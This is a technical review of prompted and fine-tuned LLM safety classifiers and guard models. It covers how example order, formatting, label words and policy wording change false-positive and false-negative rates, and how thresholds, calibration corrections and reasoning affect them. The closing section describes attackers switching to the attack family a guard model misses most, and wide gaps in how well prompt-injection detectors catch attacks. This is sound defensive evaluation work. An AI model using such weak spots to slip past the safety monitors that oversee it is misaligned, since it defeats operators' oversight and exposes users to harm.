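Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders produced accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Larger models reduced this variation on only some tasks. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders and example sets was 0.6 percentage points on film reviews but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

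With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Contextual calibration, which removes an estimated shift in the scores, raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. Order therefore probably also affects how well the scores separate the labels, although a poor estimate of the shift would leave differences too.

Good example orders did not carry over between models. One order reached 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% on the next size down. None of the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative labels was reliably good across models.

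Newer models are less sensitive to example order, but it still affects them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the examples changed. Operators who choose examples carefully but order them at random therefore overlook an effect nearly as large. If accuracy is normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points means that the best and worst of twenty random orders would typically differ by about 7 points. On news topics, the standard deviation from changing the order was 3.8 points for GPT-5 nano and 0.7 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, so operators need to measure the effect for each model.

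It is unclear whether adding examples makes order matter less. Lu and colleagues found that order still made a large difference with more examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) cites later work in which order mattered less as examples were added on tasks without reasoning, but in its own experiments order mattered more on reasoning tasks whose examples included written-out reasoning. A classifier whose examples give an explanation after each label might follow either pattern.

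No published experiment seems to have reordered a safety classifier's examples and reported the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. The closest evidence comes from changes to formatting and wording.

### Separators, label words and the wording of the policy

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and punctuation. They ran LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. On a stereotype-recognition task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to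 82.6%.

Some of this sensitivity arises when a program reads the model's answer. When the researchers required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they took the valid label to which the model assigned the highest probability. If the program in a product cannot read an answer, the product must either block the request or let it through, which adds to either the false-positive or the false-negative rate.

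The safety-classification benchmark *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports separate error rates for safe and unsafe texts. It asks a model to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to pass it. Hu also tested four small open-weight models on three test sets with the two letters swapped and, separately, with the policy reworded. Each set has about 100 safe and 100 unsafe texts. The table shows some of the results.

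| Model | Test set | Original FPR / FNR | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% | 30% / 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% | 17% / 24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 36% / 12% | 45% / 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |

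Swapping the letters barely changed Gemma's accuracy on WildGuard, from 81.5% to 82%, but it cut false alarms by three-quarters and more than doubled missed attacks.

In these four rows, swapping the letters seems to have mostly shifted Gemma's and OLMo's scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the swap moved them by roughly 0.8 to 2.7 standard deviations, while the distance between the safe and unsafe means changed by at most 0.4. Gemma seems biased towards the letter A, and OLMo towards the letter B on these two sets. By contrast, both of Llama's error rates fell on WildGuard, so the swap must have improved the separation between safe and unsafe scores.

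Rewording the policy had a smaller effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, it did not change whether false positives or false negatives were more common. Even so, Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest halved. Random variation between runs cannot explain such changes, because the error rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points across three random seeds.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found that changing the judge's prompt had large effects on the labels assigned by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude labelled six models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, as harmful or not under each of 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that Claude labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Rewording alone changed this share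 by up to 20.1 percentage points among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role description.

Without human labels, Zhang could not say which prompt was more accurate or calculate either error rate. The figures do imply a minimum change, though. With π for the share of replies that are truly harmful:

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

The replies stayed the same, so π did too. The change in the share flagged is then a weighted average of the changes in recall and in the false-positive rate, so at least one of them must have moved by about 24 points or more.

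Copyright cases caused most of the variation. Across the prompts, the share of cases that Claude called harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright and by no more than 5.4 in any other category. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is debatable, and the wording of the prompt seems to have decided such cases. Operators should break the results down by category, because the average can be stable even when the results for one category vary widely.

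*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested whether such differences are just random variation between runs. Two models each judged the quality of ten pairs of answers, 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and answer pair. The test was small and did not concern safety, but taking the majority of 20 runs removes much of the random variation.

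### A protocol for order and format

Nobody can test all 40,320 orders, but a random sample is enough to estimate how much order matters:

1. Fix the model version, policy, examples and threshold, and prepare a test set of, say, 500 safe and 200 unsafe inputs.
2. Draw 20 orders at random and save them.
3. Classify all 700 inputs with each order, which takes 14,000 calls.
4. Report the median, minimum and maximum of the false-positive rate, then the same for the false-negative rate.
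5. Run one order five times without changes, to see how much the verdicts vary on their own.

A result might read "FPR 4.0% (range 2.2% to 6.4%), FNR 11% (range 7% to 16.5%), 20 orders." The number of orders belongs in the report because ranges widen as the sample grows. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the gap between the best and worst formats by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The sample also won't contain the worst order. If no two orders tie, a new random order has a 1 in 21 chance of a higher false-positive rate than all 20 sampled orders.

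Plotting each example order as a point, with the false-positive rate on one axis and the false-negative rate on the other, helps show how order affects the classifier. Points along a falling curve suggest that order mainly shifts the scores, which adjusting the threshold can correct. If some orders have lower rates of both errors than others, order is also affecting how well the scores separate safe from unsafe content.

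The same procedure works for formatting. Combining three sets of label words ("unsafe" and "safe", "A" and "B", and the same letters with their meanings swapped), three separators (a colon, a dash and a line break) and two positions for the policy (before or after the examples) gives 18 prompts, or 12,600 calls with the examples in a single order. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moves the whole block of examples while keeping its internal order fixed. The operator should also keep the order fixed here, because otherwise an effect of order could be mistaken for an effect of position.

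Testing combinations of formatting features is safer than tuning one feature at a time. Sclar and colleagues made two single changes to a format in succession and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what would be expected if the accuracies were in random order. An operator who finds the best separator and then looks for the best label words may therefore end up with a poor pair.

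### Separating order effects from sampling noise

A false-positive rate of 4% on 500 safe inputs has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500}} \approx 0.009$$

If an operator tests two example orders on separate sets of 500 inputs, the difference between their results has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that the orders differ. Testing both orders on the same inputs allows a paired test, but a one-point gap is then a net difference of only five inputs, too few to be significant in McNemar's exact test.

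If twenty example orders are tested on the same inputs, their false-positive rates will vary somewhat by chance, even if no order is stricter overall. Suppose every order flags the same 10 safe inputs, and a random half of the orders flags each of another 20 borderline safe inputs. The average false-positive rate is 4%. The number of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 between orders, or 0.46 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates would typically be 1.7 points.

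Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two prompts, compares the observed spread with this chance spread. Let k be the number of orders, R_i the number of orders that flag safe input i, and s² the variance between orders in their number of false alarms. Then:

$$V = \sum_i \frac{R_i\,(k-R_i)}{k\,(k-1)}, \qquad Q = (k-1)\,\frac{s^2}{V}$$

V is the variance to expect if all orders are equally strict. In that case, with 20 orders, Q averages about 19 and exceeds 30 only about 5% of the time. In the example, V is 5.3. If the observed standard deviation were 2.5 false alarms, Q would be 23 and the spread could easily be due to chance. If it were 5, Q would be 90, which is clear evidence that some orders are stricter than others. The operator repeats the calculation for missed attacks on the unsafe inputs.

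### What each remedy costs

The costs below assume the test set of 700 inputs and leave out the final check on fresh data.

| Remedy | Calls to test it | Calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating labels, 20 orders | 14,000 | 1 |
| Averaging over 5 orders | 3,500 | 5 |
| Best of 20 orders on held-out data | 14,000 | 1 |
| Retrieval with a sorting rule, 3 rules | 2,100 | 1, plus a search |

Alternating safe and unsafe examples avoids a run of one label at the end of the prompt, where recency bias might give that label too much weight, and it adds nothing to the cost of a request. With four examples of each label, 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders alternate. The evidence that alternation helps is weak, since Lu and colleagues found alternating patterns, among others, unreliable across models. An operator can test ten alternating orders that end on a safe example and ten that end on an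 unsafe one. If the two groups have clearly different false-positive rates, the last label matters for that model. The operator can then compare the spread across these 20 orders with the spread across the 20 random orders to see whether alternation has helped.

An operator can run the classifier on each request with the examples in five different orders, for example, and average the scores. If each order shifts the score by an independent random amount, averaging over five orders reduces the standard deviation of the shift by 55%. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the orders share, such as one caused by the label words.

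If a model returns only verdicts, the operator can instead count votes across several example orders. Suppose a random order would flag an input 20% of the time. A majority of five random orders would flag it about 6% of the time, which helps if the input is safe but hurts if it is an attack. Requiring only one vote of the five would flag it 67% of the time. The number of votes required acts as a coarse threshold, and the operator should choose it by measuring both error rates at each setting.

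The drawback of using five orders is that a million requests require four million extra calls. An operator whose classifier outputs scores could avoid most of these calls by using the other four orders only when the score from the first is close to the threshold. If 5% of requests meet that condition, the extra calls fall to 200,000.

*Order Matters* (2024), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes a related method that replaces one prompt containing n examples with n parallel prompts containing one each. This removes the effect of order, but no prompt contains both a safe example and its unsafe counterpart. For the eight examples above, four prompts with one pair each would keep the counterparts together and require half as many prompts, though the order within each pair could still matter.

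**Choosing the best order on held-out data.** Li and colleagues report that trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on classification tasks, and that results levelled off at about 250 labelled inputs for choosing among them. An average order is often already close to the best one, so the 98% figure makes choosing look more useful than it is. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on newspaper topics was 62.5% with the average order, 64.7% with the chosen one and 66.5% with the best, so choosing captured just over half of the possible gain. On DBPedia, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model did slightly worse on the test set with the chosen order than with the average one (83.8% against 84.7%).

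The order with the lowest measured false-positive rate out of twenty will look better than it is, because its low rate is partly luck. In the example where all orders are equally strict, the lowest rate would typically be about 3.1%, but that order's expected rate on new inputs would still be 4%. If the observed standard deviation across orders were 5 false alarms, the lowest rate would typically be about 2.1% and the expected rate on new inputs about 2.5%. Most of the improvement would then be real, but the measured rate would still be too low. The operator therefore needs fresh inputs for the final estimate, and any statistical guarantee has to account for the number of prompts compared.

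Selecting an example order on the false-positive rate alone would tend to favour orders that make the classifier flag less overall. Jawad and colleagues avoid this when choosing between system prompts by setting a limit on missed attacks, then taking the prompt within that limit that passes the most harmless requests. The same rule suits example orders, but it needs many unsafe inputs, because a false-negative rate of 10% measured on 200 attacks has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

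Lu and colleagues propose a way to choose an example order without labelled data. The model writes new texts in the style of the examples and classifies them under every order, and the operator keeps the orders that spread the verdicts most evenly over the labels. This method improved accuracy by an average of 13% (relative) across 11 tasks. For a safety classifier, it selects orders that flag about half of the generated texts. That may be reasonable when the texts imitate a balanced set of examples, but an operator who applied the same rule to real traffic with 0.1% harmful requests would select the orders with the most false alarms.

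The operator also has to repeat the search for a good example order after a model update, and probably after a large change in traffic. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a chosen order did not transfer between models, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, it did not transfer between two sets of mathematics problems.

When the system retrieves new examples for each request, the operator can't test a single order in advance but can fix a sorting rule, such as placing the most similar example last. This makes verdicts easier to reproduce if the rule also breaks ties in a fixed way, but the order can still bias them. If the model favours the last label, every verdict is biased towards the label of the most similar example, which helps when that label is right for the request and does the most harm when it is wrong.

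Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which order hardly mattered once the examples were closely related to the input. Their own results suggest that order does matter, but they used random examples, so both findings may be correct. An operator can check whether order matters for a particular system by running the test set with the nearest example first, with it last, and with the examples in random order. If neither error rate changes by more than chance would explain, the sorting rule needs no further tuning.

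## Setting the threshold and correcting the confidence scores

Adding or reordering labelled examples can shift every score, so a threshold fitted to the zero-shot prompt will probably give different error rates afterwards. If the model returns probabilities, the operator can fit a new threshold after each change to the prompt. Other methods correct the probabilities themselves, with mixed results on safety classifiers.

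### Refitting the threshold

In the earlier example with bell-shaped score distributions, hard negatives lowered the mean score from −2 to −3 for safe inputs and from +2 to +1.8 for unsafe ones. The table shows what happens if the operator wants an FPR of 5%.

| Prompt | Threshold | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.47 | 5.0% | 15.3% |
| With hard negatives, old threshold | 0.47 | 1.0% | 18.7% |
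| With hard negatives, new threshold | −0.53 | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The examples seem to have made the classifier miss more attacks at the old threshold, but they cut the misses by more than half at the new one. Keeping an old threshold can also cause more false positives, which are more visible to users. If new examples raised every score by 0.75, the old threshold would give a false-positive rate of 12.6%.

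To fit the threshold, the operator can follow these steps:

1. Fix the model version, policy, examples, order and label words.
2. Collect scores on held-out safe inputs, none of which appear in the prompt or helped to choose the examples.
3. Sort the scores and choose the cut-off for the wanted FPR. With 2,000 safe inputs and a target of 1%, the classifier may flag 20, so the threshold is the 21st highest score and the classifier flags anything above it.
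4. Score held-out unsafe inputs and count the share at or below the threshold. This is the FNR.
5. Measure the FPR again on fresh safe inputs, because on the first set it is 1% by construction.

The number of safe inputs limits how low the operator can set the target FPR. With 2,000 safe inputs, the true FPR at the chosen threshold will usually lie between about 0.65% and 1.5%. With 200, the third-highest score sets the threshold, and the true FPR could be from 0.3% to 3.6%.

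Ordinary traffic can supply most of the safe inputs. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 contains about two attacks. Both may score in the top 20, which would make the threshold slightly too high. Someone can prevent this by reading the 30 or so highest-scoring requests and removing the attacks. Step 4 still needs labelled attacks, which are harder to collect.

### Temperature scaling

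Temperature scaling makes probabilities less extreme, or more so, by dividing every logit by a number T. With two labels, this divides the score by T:

$$p_T(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)/T}}$$

The operator chooses the T that maximises the likelihood of the correct labels in a validation set, so the method needs labelled inputs of both kinds. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5 and corrects overconfidence. For example, a probability of 0.97 corresponds to a score of 3.48. Dividing that score by T = 2.7 lowers the probability to 0.78, and dividing it by T = 9 lowers the probability to 0.60.

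Temperature scaling divides each score by a positive number, T. This cannot change the score's sign, so every verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same. To keep the same verdicts at any other cut-off, the operator has to adjust the cut-off for the temperature. If an operator flags inputs above 0.9 and then applies T = 2.7 without adjusting the cut-off, the classifier will flag only inputs with an original probability above 99.7%, and it will miss more attacks.

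### Contextual and batch calibration

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues based on an input without content such as "N/A" or a blank space, divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received on that input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In terms of scores, with ∅ for the empty input:

$$s_{\text{context}}(x) = s(x;C) - s(\varnothing;C)$$

This takes one extra call for each prompt and no data. It can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the classifier gives an input a 0.60 probability of being unsafe but gives an empty input 0.75. The corrected probability is:

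$$\frac{0.60/0.75}{0.60/0.75 + 0.40/0.25} = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 1.6} \approx 0.33$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. Temperature scaling with T = 3 would have lowered the same score from 0.60 to 0.53, so the verdict would have stayed unsafe.

Batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed, replaces the empty input with a batch of M real, unlabelled ones. It subtracts their average score:

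$$s_{\text{batch}}(x) = s(x;C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(x_i;C)$$

An average score of 1.1 over the batch would also reverse the verdict in the example. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten inputs were enough for good results. The operator can keep updating the average as requests arrive.

With a fixed prompt and two labels, none of the three corrections changes the order of the scores, so none improves the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. An operator who fits the threshold on labelled data will flag the same inputs with or without the corrections. Contextual and batch calibration guess a threshold when there is no labelled data. A variant of batch calibration scales the average it subtracts by a factor learned from labelled data, but with two labels this is an indirect way of fitting the threshold.

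The exception is when retrieval gives each request its own examples. Contextual calibration can then estimate a separate shift for each request and so change the order of the scores. This needs a second model call per request, and nobody seems to have tested it on a safety classifier.

### What the corrections do when the prompt contains examples

The direct evidence on prompts with examples comes from ordinary text classification. Zhao and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 model to sort news articles by topic. Contextual calibration raised accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples and from 79.1% to 84.3% with eight. With four examples, it also cut the standard deviation across different example sets from 10.9 points to 1.3. A 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model gained almost 28 points of accuracy with four examples, but its standard deviation stayed above 8 points. Apparently, the correction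 removed a large bias shared across example sets, but the choice of examples still mattered.

Zhou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models on 13 language tasks with one example per class. Batch calibration raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. Both methods helped the larger model. On one task that pairs a question with a possible answer, contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. The researchers suggest that when contextual calibration fills both slots with "N/A", the model treats the second text as following from the first because the two match. A safety classifier that checks replies also takes a pair of texts as input, so it may have the same problem.

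On another of these tasks, reordering the examples had little effect on accuracy after batch calibration. This supports the idea that order often shifts all the scores together. However, Lu and colleagues still found large differences between orderings after contextual calibration.

Batch calibration can make a safety classifier flag far too many safe requests when harmful ones are rare. After the correction, a score of 0 means "average for this batch", so the classifier flags everything above average. That works when half the inputs are unsafe. On traffic with 0.1% harmful requests and the bell-shaped scores of the zero-shot prompt, the average would be about −2, and the classifier would flag half of all safe requests. Versions that average the probabilities instead of the scores would still flag more than a third.

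### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of these corrections on safety classifiers, covering nine guard models and 12 benchmarks. Six of the models classify both user inputs and replies, and three classify only replies. They tested all nine without adding labelled examples to the prompt.

Calibration was poor throughout. On user inputs, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Most models were overconfident. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts. Two versions of Aegis, Nvidia's guard model, produced less extreme probabilities.

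The researchers also tested three generations of Llama Guard on nine test sets that contain both safe and unsafe items. The FNR was higher than the FPR in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and test set. On ToxicChat, for instance, the first Llama Guard flagged only 1.4% of safe inputs but missed 53.0% of unsafe ones. The exception was Llama Guard 3 on replies from HarmBench, with an FPR of 35.3% and an FNR of 3.7%. An operator who keeps the default threshold of 0.5 therefore usually accepts many misses in return for few false alarms, and a lower threshold might suit the product better.

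Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safety rules. Across the six models that classify both inputs and replies, ECE averaged about 51% on jailbreak inputs and 20% on the replies to them. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak inputs but an ECE of 34.9%.

If the F1 and ECE figures cover the same inputs, part of that gap must come from correct verdicts in which WildGuard had too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts are wrong, so even complete confidence in every verdict would give an ECE of no more than 13.4%. Underconfidence matters when setting the threshold, because a classifier that catches an attack with 60% confidence will miss it if the operator raises the cut-off to 70% to reduce false alarms.

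Calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. In the jailbreak test, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar, another open-weight model. These figures are rough because the groups had only 69 and 45 replies. Still, an operator who replaces the main model should check the classifier's threshold again.

### Mixed results from the corrections

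The next table shows average ECE on user inputs before and after each correction, and the probability of "safe" that each guard model assigned to a blank space.

| Guard model | Blank input "safe" | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
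| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Contextual calibration reduced ECE for five of the six models, by up to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's by almost 10. The increase seems to come from WildGuard's score of −5.3 for a blank input (see the blank-input column), which makes the correction add 5.3 to every score. A request that WildGuard had called safe with 99% confidence would then be called unsafe with 67% confidence. The results on individual test sets fit this explanation. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two sets that contain only unsafe inputs, but it rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 87% of the inputs are safe.

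Liu and colleagues treat a guard model's confidence in "safe" for a blank input as contextual bias. This is reasonable for film reviews, since an empty review is neither positive nor negative. But an empty request is safe under nearly any safety policy, so a good classifier should be confident that it is safe. Correcting for that confidence removes correct knowledge along with any bias.

The averages also make contextual calibration look better than it is for some of the other models. All seven test sets count equally, including the two with no safe inputs, so a correction that makes a model flag more can lower its average ECE while worsening calibration on ordinary traffic. Llama Guard 3's average fell slightly, but its ECE rose from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat and from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI's moderation data.

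Batch calibration raised average ECE for all six models on user inputs. The researchers suspect this happened because the test sets have very different shares of unsafe inputs. On a set of 100 requests, all unsafe, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%, which is expected because the method treats an average input as borderline.

When the models classified replies, temperature scaling reduced ECE for eight of the nine, while contextual calibration increased it for seven. The researchers attribute the increase to the difficulty of using a blank input to estimate a model's bias when the actual input has several parts. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar problem with pairs of texts.

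Temperature scaling might have done better with more suitable data. The researchers fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests, and used it for every test set. When they instead fitted Llama Guard's temperature on 100 items from the same source as one test set of user inputs, the model's ECE on that set fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. The XSTest temperature reduced it only to 26.0%. A hundred labelled inputs from the operator's own traffic may therefore improve calibration more than several hundred from a public benchmark.

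The study reports only ECE for the corrected models, so the effect of contextual and batch calibration on their false-positive and false-negative rates is unknown.

### Later results on prompted classifiers

Hu extended this work to six general-purpose models prompted as safety classifiers, again without added examples. All six were overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. A single temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The reductions were far larger than for guard models, probably in part because Hu fitted the temperatures on a random half of the same pooled data that supplied the test set.

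Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest temperature, shows how little calibration alone can achieve. It flagged 85% of safe texts on average and was right only 54% of the time. Dividing its scores by 9 brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, but it still flagged just as many safe texts.

Better-calibrated probabilities are useful when an operator wants to derive the threshold from costs. If a missed attack costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest policy is to flag every input whose probability of being unsafe exceeds:

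$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. This assumes the probabilities are calibrated to the operator's traffic, but half the inputs in Hu's test sets are unsafe. If safe and unsafe inputs keep the same score distributions but only 0.1% of requests are harmful, a calibrated 90% from a balanced set corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9%. The operator would then need a cut-off of about 99% on the balanced scale to match 9.1% in traffic. Because the difference is so large, fitting the threshold directly to a target FPR is usually safer.

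An operator can also use the scores to choose which inputs a person reviews, by setting two thresholds and sending everything between them to a reviewer. Hu measured how much this would help if reviewers took the half of the inputs with the lowest confidence. Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all inputs. OLMo 2 7B's error rate fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, because many of its mistakes had high confidence. Temperature scaling cannot help here, since it leaves the order of confidence unchanged. Few operators could review half their traffic, so the benefit in practice would be smaller.

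No published study seems to have fitted these corrections to a safety classifier before and after adding labelled examples, so it is unknown how far a temperature or an estimated bias toward one label carries over from a zero-shot prompt to a few-shot one. Adding examples changes ECE in film-review and news classification, which is a good reason to refit both.

### Reasoning and recall at low false-positive rates

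Letting a model reason before its verdict can improve accuracy but make the threshold much less useful. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a guard model on labelled data with written-out reasoning. They tested it with and without reasoning on nine safety test sets and took the score from the probabilities of the label words. Reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered recall at strict thresholds.

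| Maximum FPR | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

At the default cut-off of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe inputs but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. An operator who chose it for its accuracy and then raised the threshold to bring the false-positive rate down to 1% would miss 86% of attacks, compared with 60% for the version without reasoning.

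This seems to happen because reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. The researchers stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one safe request, this probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives also rose steadily. By the end, the wrongly flagged requests scored about as high as real attacks, so no threshold could separate them.

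Eight other models, which the researchers prompted without fine-tuning, showed the same pattern on average, but the size of the loss varied widely. Recall at an FPR of 1% fell from 31.7% to 8.1% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B but only from 32.6% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. The prompts included the output format but no labelled inputs, so it is unclear whether labelled examples would reduce the problem.

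Some results are fragile because the test sets are small. One set has only 126 safe inputs, so a 1% limit on the false-positive rate allows a single false positive, and one unusual request can decide the threshold. Small test sets cannot explain the whole effect, though, because the fine-tuned model's recall also dropped from 63.0% to 27.3% on ToxicChat, which has about 2,500 safe inputs.

Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it recovers much of the recall that reasoning loses at low false-positive rates. For Qwen2.5 32B, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% with the average. The average also had the highest accuracy, at 82.2%. However, the operator has to run the model twice, and on safety tests the gain over running without reasoning was small.

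Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. When QwQ-32B used reasoning, requiring 90% certainty raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at an FPR of 1%. Since the FPR was the same, the instruction must have improved how well the model separated safe from unsafe inputs, as well as making it more lenient. Reasoning still did worse overall than direct classification.

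### When the model hides its probabilities

Some APIs return only the verdict. Hu tested one such model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, and could report only one operating point, an FPR of 9.7% and an FNR of 19.4%. To get a score from such a model, an operator can run each input several times or ask the model to state its confidence.

**Repeated sampling.** As with reasoning models, the share of "unsafe" verdicts over several runs gives an estimated probability. The model's settings must let the answer vary between runs. Five runs can give only six different values, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold. Suppose a safe input has a 90% chance of an "unsafe" verdict on each run. All five runs will return "unsafe" 59% of the time, giving the input the same score as an obvious attack.

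There is little evidence on using agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence. Hu drew five answers per item and found that their agreement was worse at picking out wrong verdicts than the confidence the model stated, even though it needs five times as many calls. More runs would give a finer scale, but they could not correct an error that the model makes every time.

**Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model for a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, such as a number from 0 to 100. If the verdict is "unsafe", the operator uses the number as the probability of "unsafe". If the verdict is "safe", the operator subtracts the number from 100 to get that probability. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six general-purpose models. Gemma 2 9B's ECE was 0.105 with stated confidence and 0.168 with token probabilities.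 But token probabilities were better for all six models at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

For a strict threshold, the ranking matters more. Chegini and colleagues compared both kinds of score for QwQ-32B, using the same prompt:

| Score | Recall at 1% FPR, without reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

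Without reasoning, stated confidence gave a recall of zero on five of the nine test sets, probably because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which creates ties. If 2% of safe inputs get the verdict "unsafe" with the highest confidence the model states, the operator must either accept an FPR of at least 2% or flag nothing. The two kinds of score ranked inputs similarly overall, with an average correlation of 0.86, but a strict threshold depends almost entirely on the few safe inputs with the highest scores.

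With reasoning, the two scores were nearly equal on average, so an operator whose reasoning model does not expose its probabilities may lose little by using stated confidence. However, this result comes from one model, and recall was still zero on four test sets. If the product needs an FPR near 1%, a model that exposes its probabilities and answers without reasoning is probably the better choice.

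## Testing error rates across attack families

A false-negative rate is an average over whatever attacks the test set contains. Suppose it contains 100 attacks from each of five attack families, and the classifier misses 2, 3, 2, 3 and 90 of them. The FNR is 20%, which hides the fact that one family nearly always gets through. With w_f for the share of attacks that belong to family f:

$$\text{FNR} = \sum_f w_f\,\text{FNR}_f$$

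Whoever collects the test set chooses its mix of attack families. Once the classifier is in use, attackers control the mix, and if they discover the family that the classifier misses most often and switch to it, the FNR rises towards 90% without any change to the classifier.

Real detectors' false-negative rates (FNRs) can vary widely across attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts but caught between 49% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to look for injected instructions in a text. It missed 45.9% of attacks on average, but its FNR ranged from 12% to 93% across eight test sets. The researchers built four of these sets by applying eight attack strategies to different collections of text, and the FNR on those four still ranged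 from 28% to 93%. The text that carries an attack therefore seems to matter as well as the strategy, so operators should test with the kinds of documents their product handles.

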